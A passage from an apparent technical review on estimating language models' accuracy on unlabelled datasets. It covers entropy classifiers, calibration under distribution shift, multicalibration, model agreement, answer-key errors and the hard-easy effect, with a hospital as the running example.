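| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 | 0.98 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8 | 0.97 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 0.98 | 13 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.83 | 19 | 0.94 |

With the easy and hard pair, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy on the eight unseen benchmarks was at least 0.90 for every model except GPT-OSS 20B. That model produces long reasoning, so the 2,048-token response limit may have cut off many of its answers.

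The correlations are more impressive than the errors. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't compare their estimates with a constant guess, such as the average accuracy on the training benchmarks. The nine models' average accuracy was 11% on LiveMathBench and above 60% on GSM8K, so a constant guess would probably have large errors, but an error of 15 points may not be much smaller.

When the correlation is high but the error is large, most of the error is also systematic. For Gemma-3 4B with the intermediate pair, the correlation was 0.98 and the error was 14 points. If the eight true accuracies had a standard deviation of 25 points, they would typically be only about 5 points from the best straight line through the estimates. Fitting that line would remove much of the error, as in the earlier example with five datasets.

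*Operadic consistency* (2026) uses a fitted line for a different problem, estimating a new model's accuracy on a familiar dataset. The line predicts accuracy from how often a model's outputs pass a consistency check that needs no labels. When the line was fitted on eleven models, its prediction for a twelfth was off by about 3 points on average. To use this method, the hospital would first need specialists to grade eleven other models on its questions.

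#### Which training data to use

The choice of training benchmarks affected the error far more than the choice of classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four, depending on the model. The best pair, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, had a median error of 8.7 points across models, almost the same as the best set of four (8.6). The worst set of four, which contained only hard benchmarks, had an error of 19.1 points.

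Among sets of three, errors were lowest when the models answered about 40% to 65% of the training questions correctly. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro attribute this to the variety of examples. Hard problems produce few correct answers with low entropy, so a classifier trained only on them gives poor estimates for easy problems. Intermediate average accuracy is probably not enough by itself, because every model had a larger error with the intermediate pair than with the easy and hard pair. The hospital should therefore label some very easy questions as well as hard ones.

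By contrast, changing the classifier, its inputs or its training options altered the median error by at most about 3.5 points in total. The random forest had a median error of 11 points, logistic regression 12 and the neural network 15. Isotonic calibration only reduced the error from 13 points to 12. This agrees with earlier experiments on tables and images, where good calibration on the source data did not guarantee a good estimate on shifted data.

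### Good estimates from poor classifiers

A classifier that is better at separating correct answers from wrong ones may not estimate accuracy much better. In an appendix, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared the error of the accuracy estimate with the classifier's AUROC for each model on each unseen benchmark. A straight line through these points explained 0.5% of the variation in error for the easy and hard training pair, and 9.7% for the intermediate pair. Some estimates were close to the true accuracy even though the classifier was near chance on individual answers.

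The reason is that the error of the estimate is the mean gap, in which errors on single answers can cancel. Suppose the error on each answer, P̂(xᵢ) − cᵢ, is the sum of a bias b, shared by the whole dataset, and independent noise with standard deviation σ. Then

expected squared error of the estimate = b² + σ²/n

With a bias of 5 points and noise of 40 points per question, the typical error is 6.4 points for 100 questions and 5.03 for 5,000. More questions can reduce the noise to almost nothing, but the typical error can't fall below the 5 points of bias. The benchmarks in this experiment mostly have hundreds or thousands of questions, so errors of 13 or 15 points must be almost entirely bias.

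Memoli Buffa and Del Corro conclude that the estimate depends on calibration and not on discrimination. The estimate needs only a mean gap of zero, but keeping the gap small on several datasets requires a classifier that can tell easy datasets from hard ones. Suppose a classifier correctly gives every answer in an easy dataset a probability of 0.8, the dataset's true accuracy, and every answer in an equally large hard dataset 0.3, also the true accuracy. The AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.75 on the pooled answers, because correct answers come more often from the easy dataset. A classifier that could not tell the two datasets apart would predict 55% for both. The hospital can therefore accept a score that can't pick out the wrong answers among its own questions, as long as the score changes when the questions get harder.

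### Two opposite results for ATC

ATC had the lowest overall error in this experiment. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran it with each of the 17 numbers in turn as the score. The table gives median errors in percentage points for the random forest and some of the ATC versions:

| Estimator | All 385 training sets | Easy and hard pair | Intermediate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC, maximum entropy | 8 | 9 | 8 |
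| ATC, summed log-probability | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| ATC, summed entropy | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Random forest on ten numbers | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| ATC, mean entropy | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| ATC, average log-probability | 17 | 15 | 22 |

The random forest was better for some models. With the easy and hard pair, its error for Phi-3.5-Mini was 3 points, compared with 6 for ATC. But ATC, which uses a single threshold, was much less sensitive to the choice of training benchmarks.

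In Fu and colleagues' 2023 experiment, ATC's estimates were off by 20 to 38 points. Nobody has run the two set-ups on the same data, so any explanation of the difference is an inference, though the published numbers narrow down the possible explanations.

The choice of score changed ATC's error from 8 points to 17 on the same answers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues used the summed log-probability for open questions, and the same score had a median error of only 9 points on the science and mathematics benchmarks. The sum may measure something different on those benchmarks. The answers in the 2023 experiment were short, often just a name, so the sum mostly reflected how improbable that name was. A sum over written-out working also reflects the length of the working, which in turn reflects the problem's difficulty.

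Fu and colleagues also fitted a separate threshold on each labelled dataset and averaged the resulting estimates. The averaging itself can't have caused the failure, because for estimates Â₁, …, Âᵣ from r datasets,

| (1/r) Σⱼ Âⱼ − A | ≤ (1/r) Σⱼ | Âⱼ − A |

The individual thresholds must have been at least as far off on average. A single threshold fitted on several datasets together might have done better. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro presumably fitted theirs this way, and 330 of their 385 training sets contain three or four benchmarks.

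The mixture of tasks probably explains part of the difference on multiple-choice questions. A threshold of 0.3 could be reasonable for questions with eight options, but with two options the chosen answer always scores at least 0.5, so ATC would predict an accuracy of 100%. This explanation doesn't apply to MMLU, where every question has four options and ATC was still off by 20 to 25 points.

On MMLU, the two OPT models were close to guessing in every subject. Any difference in their confidence between subjects therefore had little to do with accuracy, but ATC would still have predicted different accuracies. On the science and mathematics benchmarks, accuracy varied widely and entropy varied with it. ATC was also about 20 points off on MMLU for LLaMA-13B, but guessing can't explain that error because the model scored well above chance. Its confidence scores came from the probabilities of a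 single token, which may depend more on the style of a subject's questions than the entropy of long written working does. Having the same model answer MMLU with and without written working would test this.

### Estimates for open-ended chat

Many requests to language models have no correct answer to compare a response with, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried to predict the scores that another language model would give the responses. They used WildBench, a collection of real user requests in 11 categories such as creative writing. The same nine models produced about 1,300 responses each, and GPT-5.4-Mini scored every response from 1 to 10.

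They trained a random forest on ten categories, predicted the average score of the eleventh, and repeated this for each category. Leaving out a category with high scores lowers the training average, and therefore the prediction for that category. To remove this effect, they subtracted the training average from each prediction. The results therefore measure whether the method orders the categories correctly, not how far the predicted scores were from the judge's.

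| Model | Correlation with judge's scores | 95% interval | Correlation using length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.84 | 0.49 to 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | −0.09 to 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Ministral-3 8B | 0.38 | −0.28 to 0.80 | −0.14 |
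| Qwen3 4B | 0.22 | −0.44 to 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Ministral-3 3B | −0.22 | −0.72 to 0.44 | 0.11 |

Four models had a clear correlation. For the other five, the interval includes zero, but with only 11 categories it also includes some fairly strong correlations. Ministral-3 3B had a correlation of −0.22 on chat, despite 0.98 on the science and mathematics benchmarks. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro have no explanation for the differences between models and recommend checking each model before relying on the method.

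Judges of this kind tend to prefer long responses, so the method might have worked only by detecting length. The last column of the table makes this unlikely for three of the four successful models. The result for Llama-3.1 8B is less clear, because length alone had a correlation of 0.75. Adding length to the entropy numbers hardly changed any of the stronger correlations, but this is weak evidence, since length can already be calculated from the full set of 17 numbers by dividing the summed entropy by the mean.

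The most useful measures also differed from those in mathematics. For Phi-3.5-Mini, summed entropy was one of the best signs of a wrong answer in mathematics, but its correlation with the judge's category scores was only 0.14, compared with 0.91 for mean entropy. As published, the correlation for mean entropy is positive, so categories with higher entropy had better scores, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. This would make sense if tasks like creative writing, which allow many good next words, also got high scores. But the direction is uncertain, because the published correlations for the lowest token probability and its negative logarithm have the same sign, and they should have opposite signs because one measure falls as the other rises. If the published direction is right, a classifier trained on mathematics would rank chat categories backwards.

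Even a perfect prediction of the judge's score would only be as good as the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes, as one of its baselines, an estimator that treats the average of a judge's verdicts as the truth. If the judge rejects a share m of the good answers and accepts a share f of the bad ones, that average is

A(1 − m) + (1 − A)f

With a true accuracy of 70%, m = 0.05 and f = 0.30, the judge's verdicts would give an accuracy of 75.5%. Judging more answers would not reduce this error, and a classifier trained on the verdicts would reproduce it. The hospital could use such a classifier to find the departments where a judge would give the lowest scores, but it would still need specialists to measure how often the judge is wrong about medicine.

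### Other learned scores on unseen datasets

Several other studies have trained a classifier on some datasets and tested it on others. Most of them report AUROC:

| Study | What the classifier reads | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Question | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Jafar and colleagues, medical questions | Internal state before the answer | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Jafar and colleagues, reading comprehension | Internal state before the answer | 0.76 | 0.71 |
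| Alves and Vermeersch | Internal state after the answer | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Question and answer | 0.895 | 0.896 |

In these results, classifiers that see the answer keep more of their advantage when the dataset changes. Nguyen's explanation is that a classifier that sees only the question learns which topics are hard in its training data, and a new dataset has different topics. The average log-probability of the answer, which needs no training, improved from 0.68 to 0.78 on the same change of dataset. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so the pattern across the table is only suggestive.

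*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the hospital's situation. It tests Gemma-3 4B on nine collections of medical questions, from licensing exams to messages from patients. The model's error rate ranged from 6% on two collections to 72% on another, so knowing that a dataset is medical barely helps to predict accuracy. Classifiers trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth had an AUROC of 0.63. Using only 250 of the model's 2,560 internal values raised this to 0.69, but 250 values chosen at random did almost as well (0.68), so most of the gain came from having fewer inputs. Classifiers trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, did no better than chance.

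Studies disagree about how well classifiers trained on a model's internal states transfer to other datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a classifier trained on GSM8K worked well on OlympiadBench, and one trained on OlympiadBench worked nearly as well on GSM8K. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the activation patterns that mark correct answers are almost unrelated for different types of task, which may explain failures across tasks. Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared classifiers with a rule of always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the classifier beat the rule by 18.9 points on familiar datasets and 15.2 on new ones. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, it did worse than the rule on new datasets. Better training data may help. In *Generalizable Probes for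 Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), balancing the training answers across four classes to control for misleading features of the answers improved results in five of six tests on unfamiliar data, all with models under 3 billion parameters.

But AUROC was almost unrelated to the error of the accuracy estimate in the Entropy Sentinel experiment, so these results are weak evidence about dataset averages. Calibration on the new dataset is more informative, but fewer studies report it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on eight models' answers to MMLU questions to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct. On TriviaQA, the classifier ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the classifier trained on TriviaQA, so its average prediction could be up to 10.5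 percentage points away from the true accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues reduced the ECE to 0.031 by recalibrating with labels for 5% of TriviaQA. That is a good result for single answers, but the method needs too many labels to be worthwhile for estimating accuracy on a dataset. Their datasets had about 14,000 answers, so 5% is around 700 labels, and a random sample of that size would estimate the accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.9 points without any recalibration.

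Calibration worsened less when the model changed than when the dataset changed. The ECE was 0.017 and 0.029 on MMLU questions answered by two models absent from the training data. Xiao and colleagues also found that a language model predicts the correctness of its own answers no better than another model does. A hospital that uses a closed model could therefore have an open model score the answers, without access to the closed model's token probabilities.

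Alves and Vermeersch don't report an average prediction for their six unseen datasets, but their other figures allow a rough check. Accuracy was 81% on familiar data and 65% on the new datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted 76% of the correct answers on familiar data, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. On the new datasets, these figures were 63% and 88%. The share of all answers above the threshold was therefore

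familiar data: 0.76 × 0.81 / 0.95 = 65%    new data: 0.63 × 0.65 / 0.88 = 47%

This share fell by 18 points while accuracy fell by 16. Subtracting 18 points from the accuracy on familiar data would have given an estimate of 63%, which is 2 points too low. However, this calculation pools all six datasets, so larger errors on individual datasets could have cancelled out.

The hospital could also avoid the change of dataset by training on its own unlabeled questions. Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a second response to the same question will agree with the first, then recalibrate it with isotonic regression. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average ECE across nine reasoning models, measured against correctness, was 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on non-mathematical questions. When they came from different datasets, these figures rose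 to 0.095 and 0.157.

For a dataset estimate, though, the classifier adds almost no information beyond the agreement rate. Isotonic regression preserves the average of the data it is fitted to, so the mean prediction on those questions equals the share of response pairs that agree. The hospital could count those pairs instead of training the classifier, but either estimate would measure agreement, not accuracy.

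## What must stay the same for the estimate to hold

Suppose two hospitals ask a model the same 5,000 questions but follow different treatment guidelines, so the correct answers differ on 1,000 of them. The model gives both hospitals the same answers and confidence scores, so every estimator in the previous sections returns the same number for both. If the model gives the first hospital's correct answer on all 1,000 of those questions, its accuracy could be 80% there and 60% at the second hospital. The user can't tell from the unlabelled data which hospital the estimate describes, and so has to assume something about how the correct answers relate to the questions or to the scores.

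### The impossibility result

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume the user knows far more than a real hospital would: the full distribution of questions x and correct answers y in the source data, p_s(x, y), and the full distribution of target questions, p_t(x). Even then, the user can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and the user's assumptions leave only one possibility for p_t(y | x), the target distribution of correct answers given the question.

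One direction of the proof is immediate, because anyone who knows p_t(y | x) can compute the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two distributions of correct answers to yes-or-no questions, p and p′, both fit everything the user knows but differ on some questions. Take a classifier that, on each of those questions, picks the answer that is more likely under p′ than under p. Then

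accuracy under p′ − accuracy under p = Σₓ p_t(x) · |p(yes | x) − p′(yes | x)| > 0

The data are the same in both cases and the accuracies differ, so no method can be right in both.

Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since p_t(y | x) would provide both. The hospital's problem can be easier because the proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two distributions, whereas the hospital has one fixed model. Two possible answer keys can differ on individual questions and still give that model the same score over all 5,000. The hospital can therefore know how many questions the model got right without knowing the correct answers, but only if it assumes something about the model, such as calibration.

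### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers usually restrict how the target data may differ from the source data. Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the correct answers to a given question do not, so p(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the distribution of questions for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. Under concept shift, the correct answers to the same questions change, as when a hospital adopts new guidelines.

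Under either of the first two assumptions, the user can estimate accuracy by giving more weight to labelled source examples that are more common in the target data. But the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data, as Garg and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Suppose a blood test averages 4 in healthy people and 6 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. In the source data, 80% of people are healthy, so the most accurate rule diagnoses illness above about 5.7 and is right 88.8% of the time. The unlabelled target results are an equal mix of the two curves.

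Under label shift, half of the people are now sick. The rule misses 38% of them, and its accuracy falls to 78.8%. Under covariate shift, high results have become more common, but each result means what it meant before, and the rule's accuracy is 84.9%. An estimator that is right in one case is 6 points off in the other. (Garg and colleagues state that the two figures differ for every classifier, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. With equal numbers of healthy and sick people in the source data and a cut-off of 5, the two accuracies are the same.)

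Label shift suits diagnoses but not multiple-choice exams, where the letter of the correct option is arbitrary. Covariate shift seems a safer assumption for a language model, because the text of a question usually determines its answer, but reweighting also requires that every target question could have occurred in the source data. The hospital's questions appear in no exam, so the hospital would have to describe them more coarsely, perhaps by specialty and length, and assume that the model is equally accurate on all questions with the same description. This assumption can easily fail, because two cardiology questions of the same length can differ in difficulty.

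Social scientists face the same problem when they apply a result from one site to another. *Beyond reweighting* cites a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. Some methods allow more to change at once. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) guarantees that accuracy can be determined if the labels and only a few features shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on accuracy estimation still makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

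### The condition for average confidence

Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let S be its confidence score, and let w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x) be the ratio of a question's frequency in the target data to its frequency in the source data. Suppose that the same model answers both sets and that its chance of being correct on a given question does not change. Then

A(target) − conf(target) = E[w(C − S)] = E[C − S] + Cov(w, C − S)

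where the averages and the covariance are over the source data. The second step uses the fact that w averages 1 there. The term E[C − S] is the source mean gap with its sign reversed. The difference of confidences removes exactly this term, so the covariance is that estimator's entire error.

In this invented example, the model is slightly underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones:

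| Questions | Share of source | Share of target | w | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 90% | 92% |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 70% | 62% |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 86% on the source data, but on the target data they are 76% and 71%. The covariance is negative (−0.05) because w is high where accuracy is lower than confidence.

Calibrating the scores on the source data would solve this problem. After changing 0.90 to 0.92 and 0.70 to 0.62, the average over the target data is 71%, the correct value. Source calibration is enough whenever all questions with the same score have the same weight w, because calibration makes C − S average zero at every score, so the weighted average is zero too. The hospital's questions can therefore be much harder than the source questions, as long as the model's scores fall accordingly. But among questions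 with the same score, the hospital must not have a larger share of hard ones than the source data does. In the earlier example of two pooled datasets, a target that contains only the harder dataset violates this condition.

The size of the error has a simple limit. If d(x) is the expected value of C − S on question x, then

|Cov(w, C − S)| ≤ SD(w) · SD(d)

In the example, this is 1.25 × 4 = 5 points. So the covariance is small if the hospital's mix of questions resembles the source mix, or if miscalibration is about the same on all questions.

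#### Hidden regions of miscalibration

The hospital can't measure d(x) on its own questions, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimated it on four benchmarks, including the medical exam questions of MedMCQA. They trained a network to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averaged C − S over each question's neighbours. A penalty for very small neighbourhoods kept the network from memorising individual errors. They used this average to divide held-out test questions into regions where the model was overconfident or underconfident.

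In 18 of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions was at least 0.06 higher than on the benchmark as a whole. In those 18, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average, so a new dataset could easily consist mostly of such questions. In several model families, d(x) varied more in larger models. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. They used only base models because the scores of base models cover a wider range than those of chat models.

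*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that calibration differed between types of question that can be identified in advance. One model was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions, which caused most of its miscalibration, but slightly underconfident on questions with no knowable answer. On those questions, models tended to state 25% confidence even when they were right far more often than that.

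### Calibration for many targets at once

If the hospital knew w, it could check whether the weighted average of C − S is zero on labelled source data. Without knowing w, it can require the average to be near zero for a whole list of possible weightings. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, require a prediction p(x) of an outcome Y to satisfy

|E[c(X) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α, for every function c in the list

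The paper calls this condition multicalibration, but it is multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, applied to weightings instead of groups. If Y is correctness and the list includes w, the left side is the estimate's error on the target data, so that error is at most α. If the list doesn't include w, the paper proves that the error exceeds that of reweighting by at most α plus a measure of how badly the listed functions describe the real shift.

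The method for obtaining such predictions starts with an ordinary model and uses regression to look for a weighting under which the model's predictions are biased. It then corrects the predictions and repeats the search until no such weighting remains. This requires labelled source data but no target data, so the same predictions can be used for many targets.

Kim and colleagues tested this on US health surveys, using one survey of 20,050 adults to predict the share of people in another who would die within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. Assuming the same rate in both gave an error of 10.1 points, and reweighting reduced this to 2.4. An ordinary random forest had an error of 1.1 points, and a multicalibrated forest 0.5. Among people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, multicalibration reduced the forest's error from 6.0 points to 1.8,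 but among those over 75 it raised the error from 0.5 to 2.2.

A second experiment, on voting rates under artificially strong shifts, showed how much the list matters. The error stayed low when Kim and colleagues searched for biased weightings with linear regression, but it was considerable when they searched with decision trees and the shift followed a logistic formula.

The hospital could use the same procedure to predict correctness from the confidence score, the specialty and other features of each question. The estimate would still depend on those features capturing whatever makes the hospital's questions different.

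### Recalibration with reweighted data

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, deal with one target at a time. They train a classifier h to tell target examples from source examples, and turn its output into a weight for each labelled source example:

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · h(x) / (1 − h(x))

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target examples. With equal numbers, a source example that h gives a 75% chance of being from the target data has a weight of 3. They then fit a calibration curve to the weighted source data, apply it to the target scores and average the results. The corrected scores are thus calibrated for the target mix, if the weights are right and covariate shift is the only change.

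One test used yes-or-no predictions from US census tables, with 959 combinations of dataset and model and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. Each error was divided by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in a batch. On this scale, a perfect estimate of the long-run accuracy would have an average absolute error of about 0.8.

| Estimator | Error, accuracy | Error, F1 |
|---|---|---|
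| No change assumed | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences, fitted | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Average confidence, calibrated on source | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Reweighted source labels | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Average confidence, recalibrated with weights | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The new method had the smallest error in both columns, but its advantage in accuracy was slight. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is 0.9 percentage points, so reweighting improved on ordinary calibration by 0.1 points. The gain was larger when performance had changed a lot. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that a newer method did 30% to 70% better than its own baselines, again with the largest gains under the most harmful shifts.

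Białek and colleagues warn that their method fails under concept shift and for target examples unlike any in the source data, and that it works best with few features, all of which matters for text. A classifier that reads the full questions could probably tell a nurse's question from an exam question almost every time. Nearly all the source questions would then have weights close to zero, and the calibration curve would depend on the few others. The hospital would do better to use a few coarse features, although these might miss important differences.

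### Agreement between models

The hospital could also run several models and count how often they agree. This appears to avoid calibration altogether, but it needs a calibration assumption of its own. Suppose a share q_k of the models gives answer k to a question. Then

chance that two randomly chosen models agree = Σₖ q_k²
average accuracy of the models = the share q_k of the correct answer

If seven of ten models answer A and three answer B, two models drawn at random with replacement have a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% chance of agreeing. The models' average accuracy on this question is 70% if A is correct and 30% if B is. Over many questions with this split, average accuracy is also 58% if A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. If A is always correct, accuracy is 70% and agreement is 12 points too low. If A and B are each correct half the time, accuracy is 50% and agreement is 8 points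 too high. Agreement therefore matches accuracy when the vote shares are calibrated probabilities. The same holds for repeated samples from one model, with the model's probability of giving each answer in place of the vote share.

A method by Jiang, Nagarajan, Baek and Kolter estimates accuracy from the disagreement between networks. Garg and colleagues note that it needs calibration on the target data, and that networks calibrated on source data rarely stay calibrated on new data. Other methods use only a correlation between agreement and accuracy. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) points out that one of them requires training a new set of models for each dataset, which is hardly practical with large language models. Models trained on much the same text can also make the same mistakes, so that agreement stays high while accuracy falls.

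### Four hard cases

#### An answer key with errors

Measured accuracy depends on the answer key as well as the model. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. They then compared models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

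| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

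(The calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike the ECE, it squares the gap in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, so it is never smaller than the ECE.)

Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points, while average confidence over the whole set hardly changed. An estimate from average confidence would therefore have been almost the same for both versions of the set, much as in the example of the two hospitals. On the questions whose text or answer the experts had corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

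When the experts repaired a faulty question, average confidence on it rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Correcting a wrong answer in the key doesn't change confidence, because the model never sees the key. The reported gains in accuracy may be somewhat too large, because Zhai and colleagues could send a question back to the experts when several strong models had all failed it. This check is more likely to find errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them.

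#### Common misconceptions

Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on a large medical exam, and 2% of the answers with a score of 0.9 concern popular myths, on which the model is right only 40% of the time. It is right on 91% of the other answers with that score, so its accuracy across all of them is still 90%. On a dataset made up entirely of questions about such myths, the model would have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 40%.

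Here w is 50 for the myths and zero for everything else, even though the scores are the same. Calibrating on the source data doesn't help, and ATC would count all these answers as correct if its threshold were below 0.9. Repeated sampling may not help either, since the model may repeat the myth every time. A few dozen labelled questions about myths would expose the problem, but someone would have to think to collect them.

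#### Instructions to answer wrongly

If a user tells a model to give wrong answers, its answers to the same questions change, and so does its chance of being correct on each question. The derivation for average confidence then no longer applies. Scores based on token probabilities would probably stay high, because they measure how likely the model is to write an answer, and a model that follows the instruction is likely to write a wrong one. Average confidence could be 90% while accuracy is near zero.

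Stated confidence could behave differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. The estimate would then be exact, provided that the model states its confidence honestly even when it answers dishonestly. The hospital is more likely to encounter a milder case, such as a prompt that asks the model to answer as a worried patient would. Any labelled data should therefore come from the same prompt.

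#### Only questions that models failed

Some benchmark makers discard the questions that existing models answer correctly, and this selection itself breaks calibration. Suppose a model has a confidence score of 0.8 on every question. It answers half of the questions correctly every time and each of the others correctly in 60% of attempts, so its average accuracy is 80% and its scores are calibrated. After one attempt, the benchmark makers keep only the questions it got wrong, which all come from the second half. On a new attempt at these questions, the model's accuracy is 60%, but its confidence is still 80%.

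If μ is the model's expected accuracy on a question, and the scores were calibrated before the selection, then among the remaining questions with score v

confidence − accuracy = Var(μ | s = v) / (1 − v)

In the example, this is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. The gap disappears only if all questions with the same score are equally hard for the model. At the other extreme, a model that gives the same answer every time will get every remaining question wrong, whatever its scores.

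Humanity's Last Exam is such a benchmark. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says that the low scores are partly by design and that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that most models had calibration errors above 70 in 2025. Six of the seven newer models in the table have errors below 70 on the original questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 has an error of 40.

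These newer models did not exist when the makers filtered the questions, so the selection affects them only to the extent that they fail on the same questions as older models. Some of the remaining error comes from the answer key, and some probably comes from models' general tendency to be overconfident on difficult tasks. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributes. The hospital could accidentally create a dataset like this if its staff mostly submitted questions on which an earlier chatbot had misled them.

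## How language models' confidence responds to task difficulty

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% on exam questions to 60% on the hospital's questions, its average confidence has to fall by about 30 points to remain a good estimate of its accuracy. In most tests of language models, confidence falls by much less. The hospital would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy, and the harder its questions, the larger the error would be.

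### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the hard-easy effect: people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but lowers confidence only as far as the test-taker notices it. Michael and colleagues apply the same explanation to language models.

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated the probability that each answer was correct. They report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. (Weighting their published results by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, also a 9-point gap.) The table gives averages over the 11 models for five of the six question sets. It omits the sixth, in which the models only judged answers that the researchers supplied.

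| Question set | Accuracy | Average confidence | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.4 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.4 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. But difficulty is not the only influence on confidence. Reading comprehension had lower average confidence than the logic puzzles, even though its accuracy was 36 points higher.

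Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty and keep everything else the same. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence rose less than the actual probability as the range widened. Confidence went from 34.2% for the 1-year range to 80.5% for the 20-year range, while the actual probability went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

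The researchers also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does on harder tasks, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a coefficient of 0.996.

Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. In a review by a language model, about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values. Almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 did, but those two models' coefficients were still only 0.18 and 0.33.

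### Reading accuracy back from confidence

If confidence responds weakly but regularly to difficulty, a user with a few labelled datasets can correct for this. Suppose a model has these invented results:

| | Easy dataset | Medium dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 75% | 35% |
| Average confidence | 92% | 86% | 74% |
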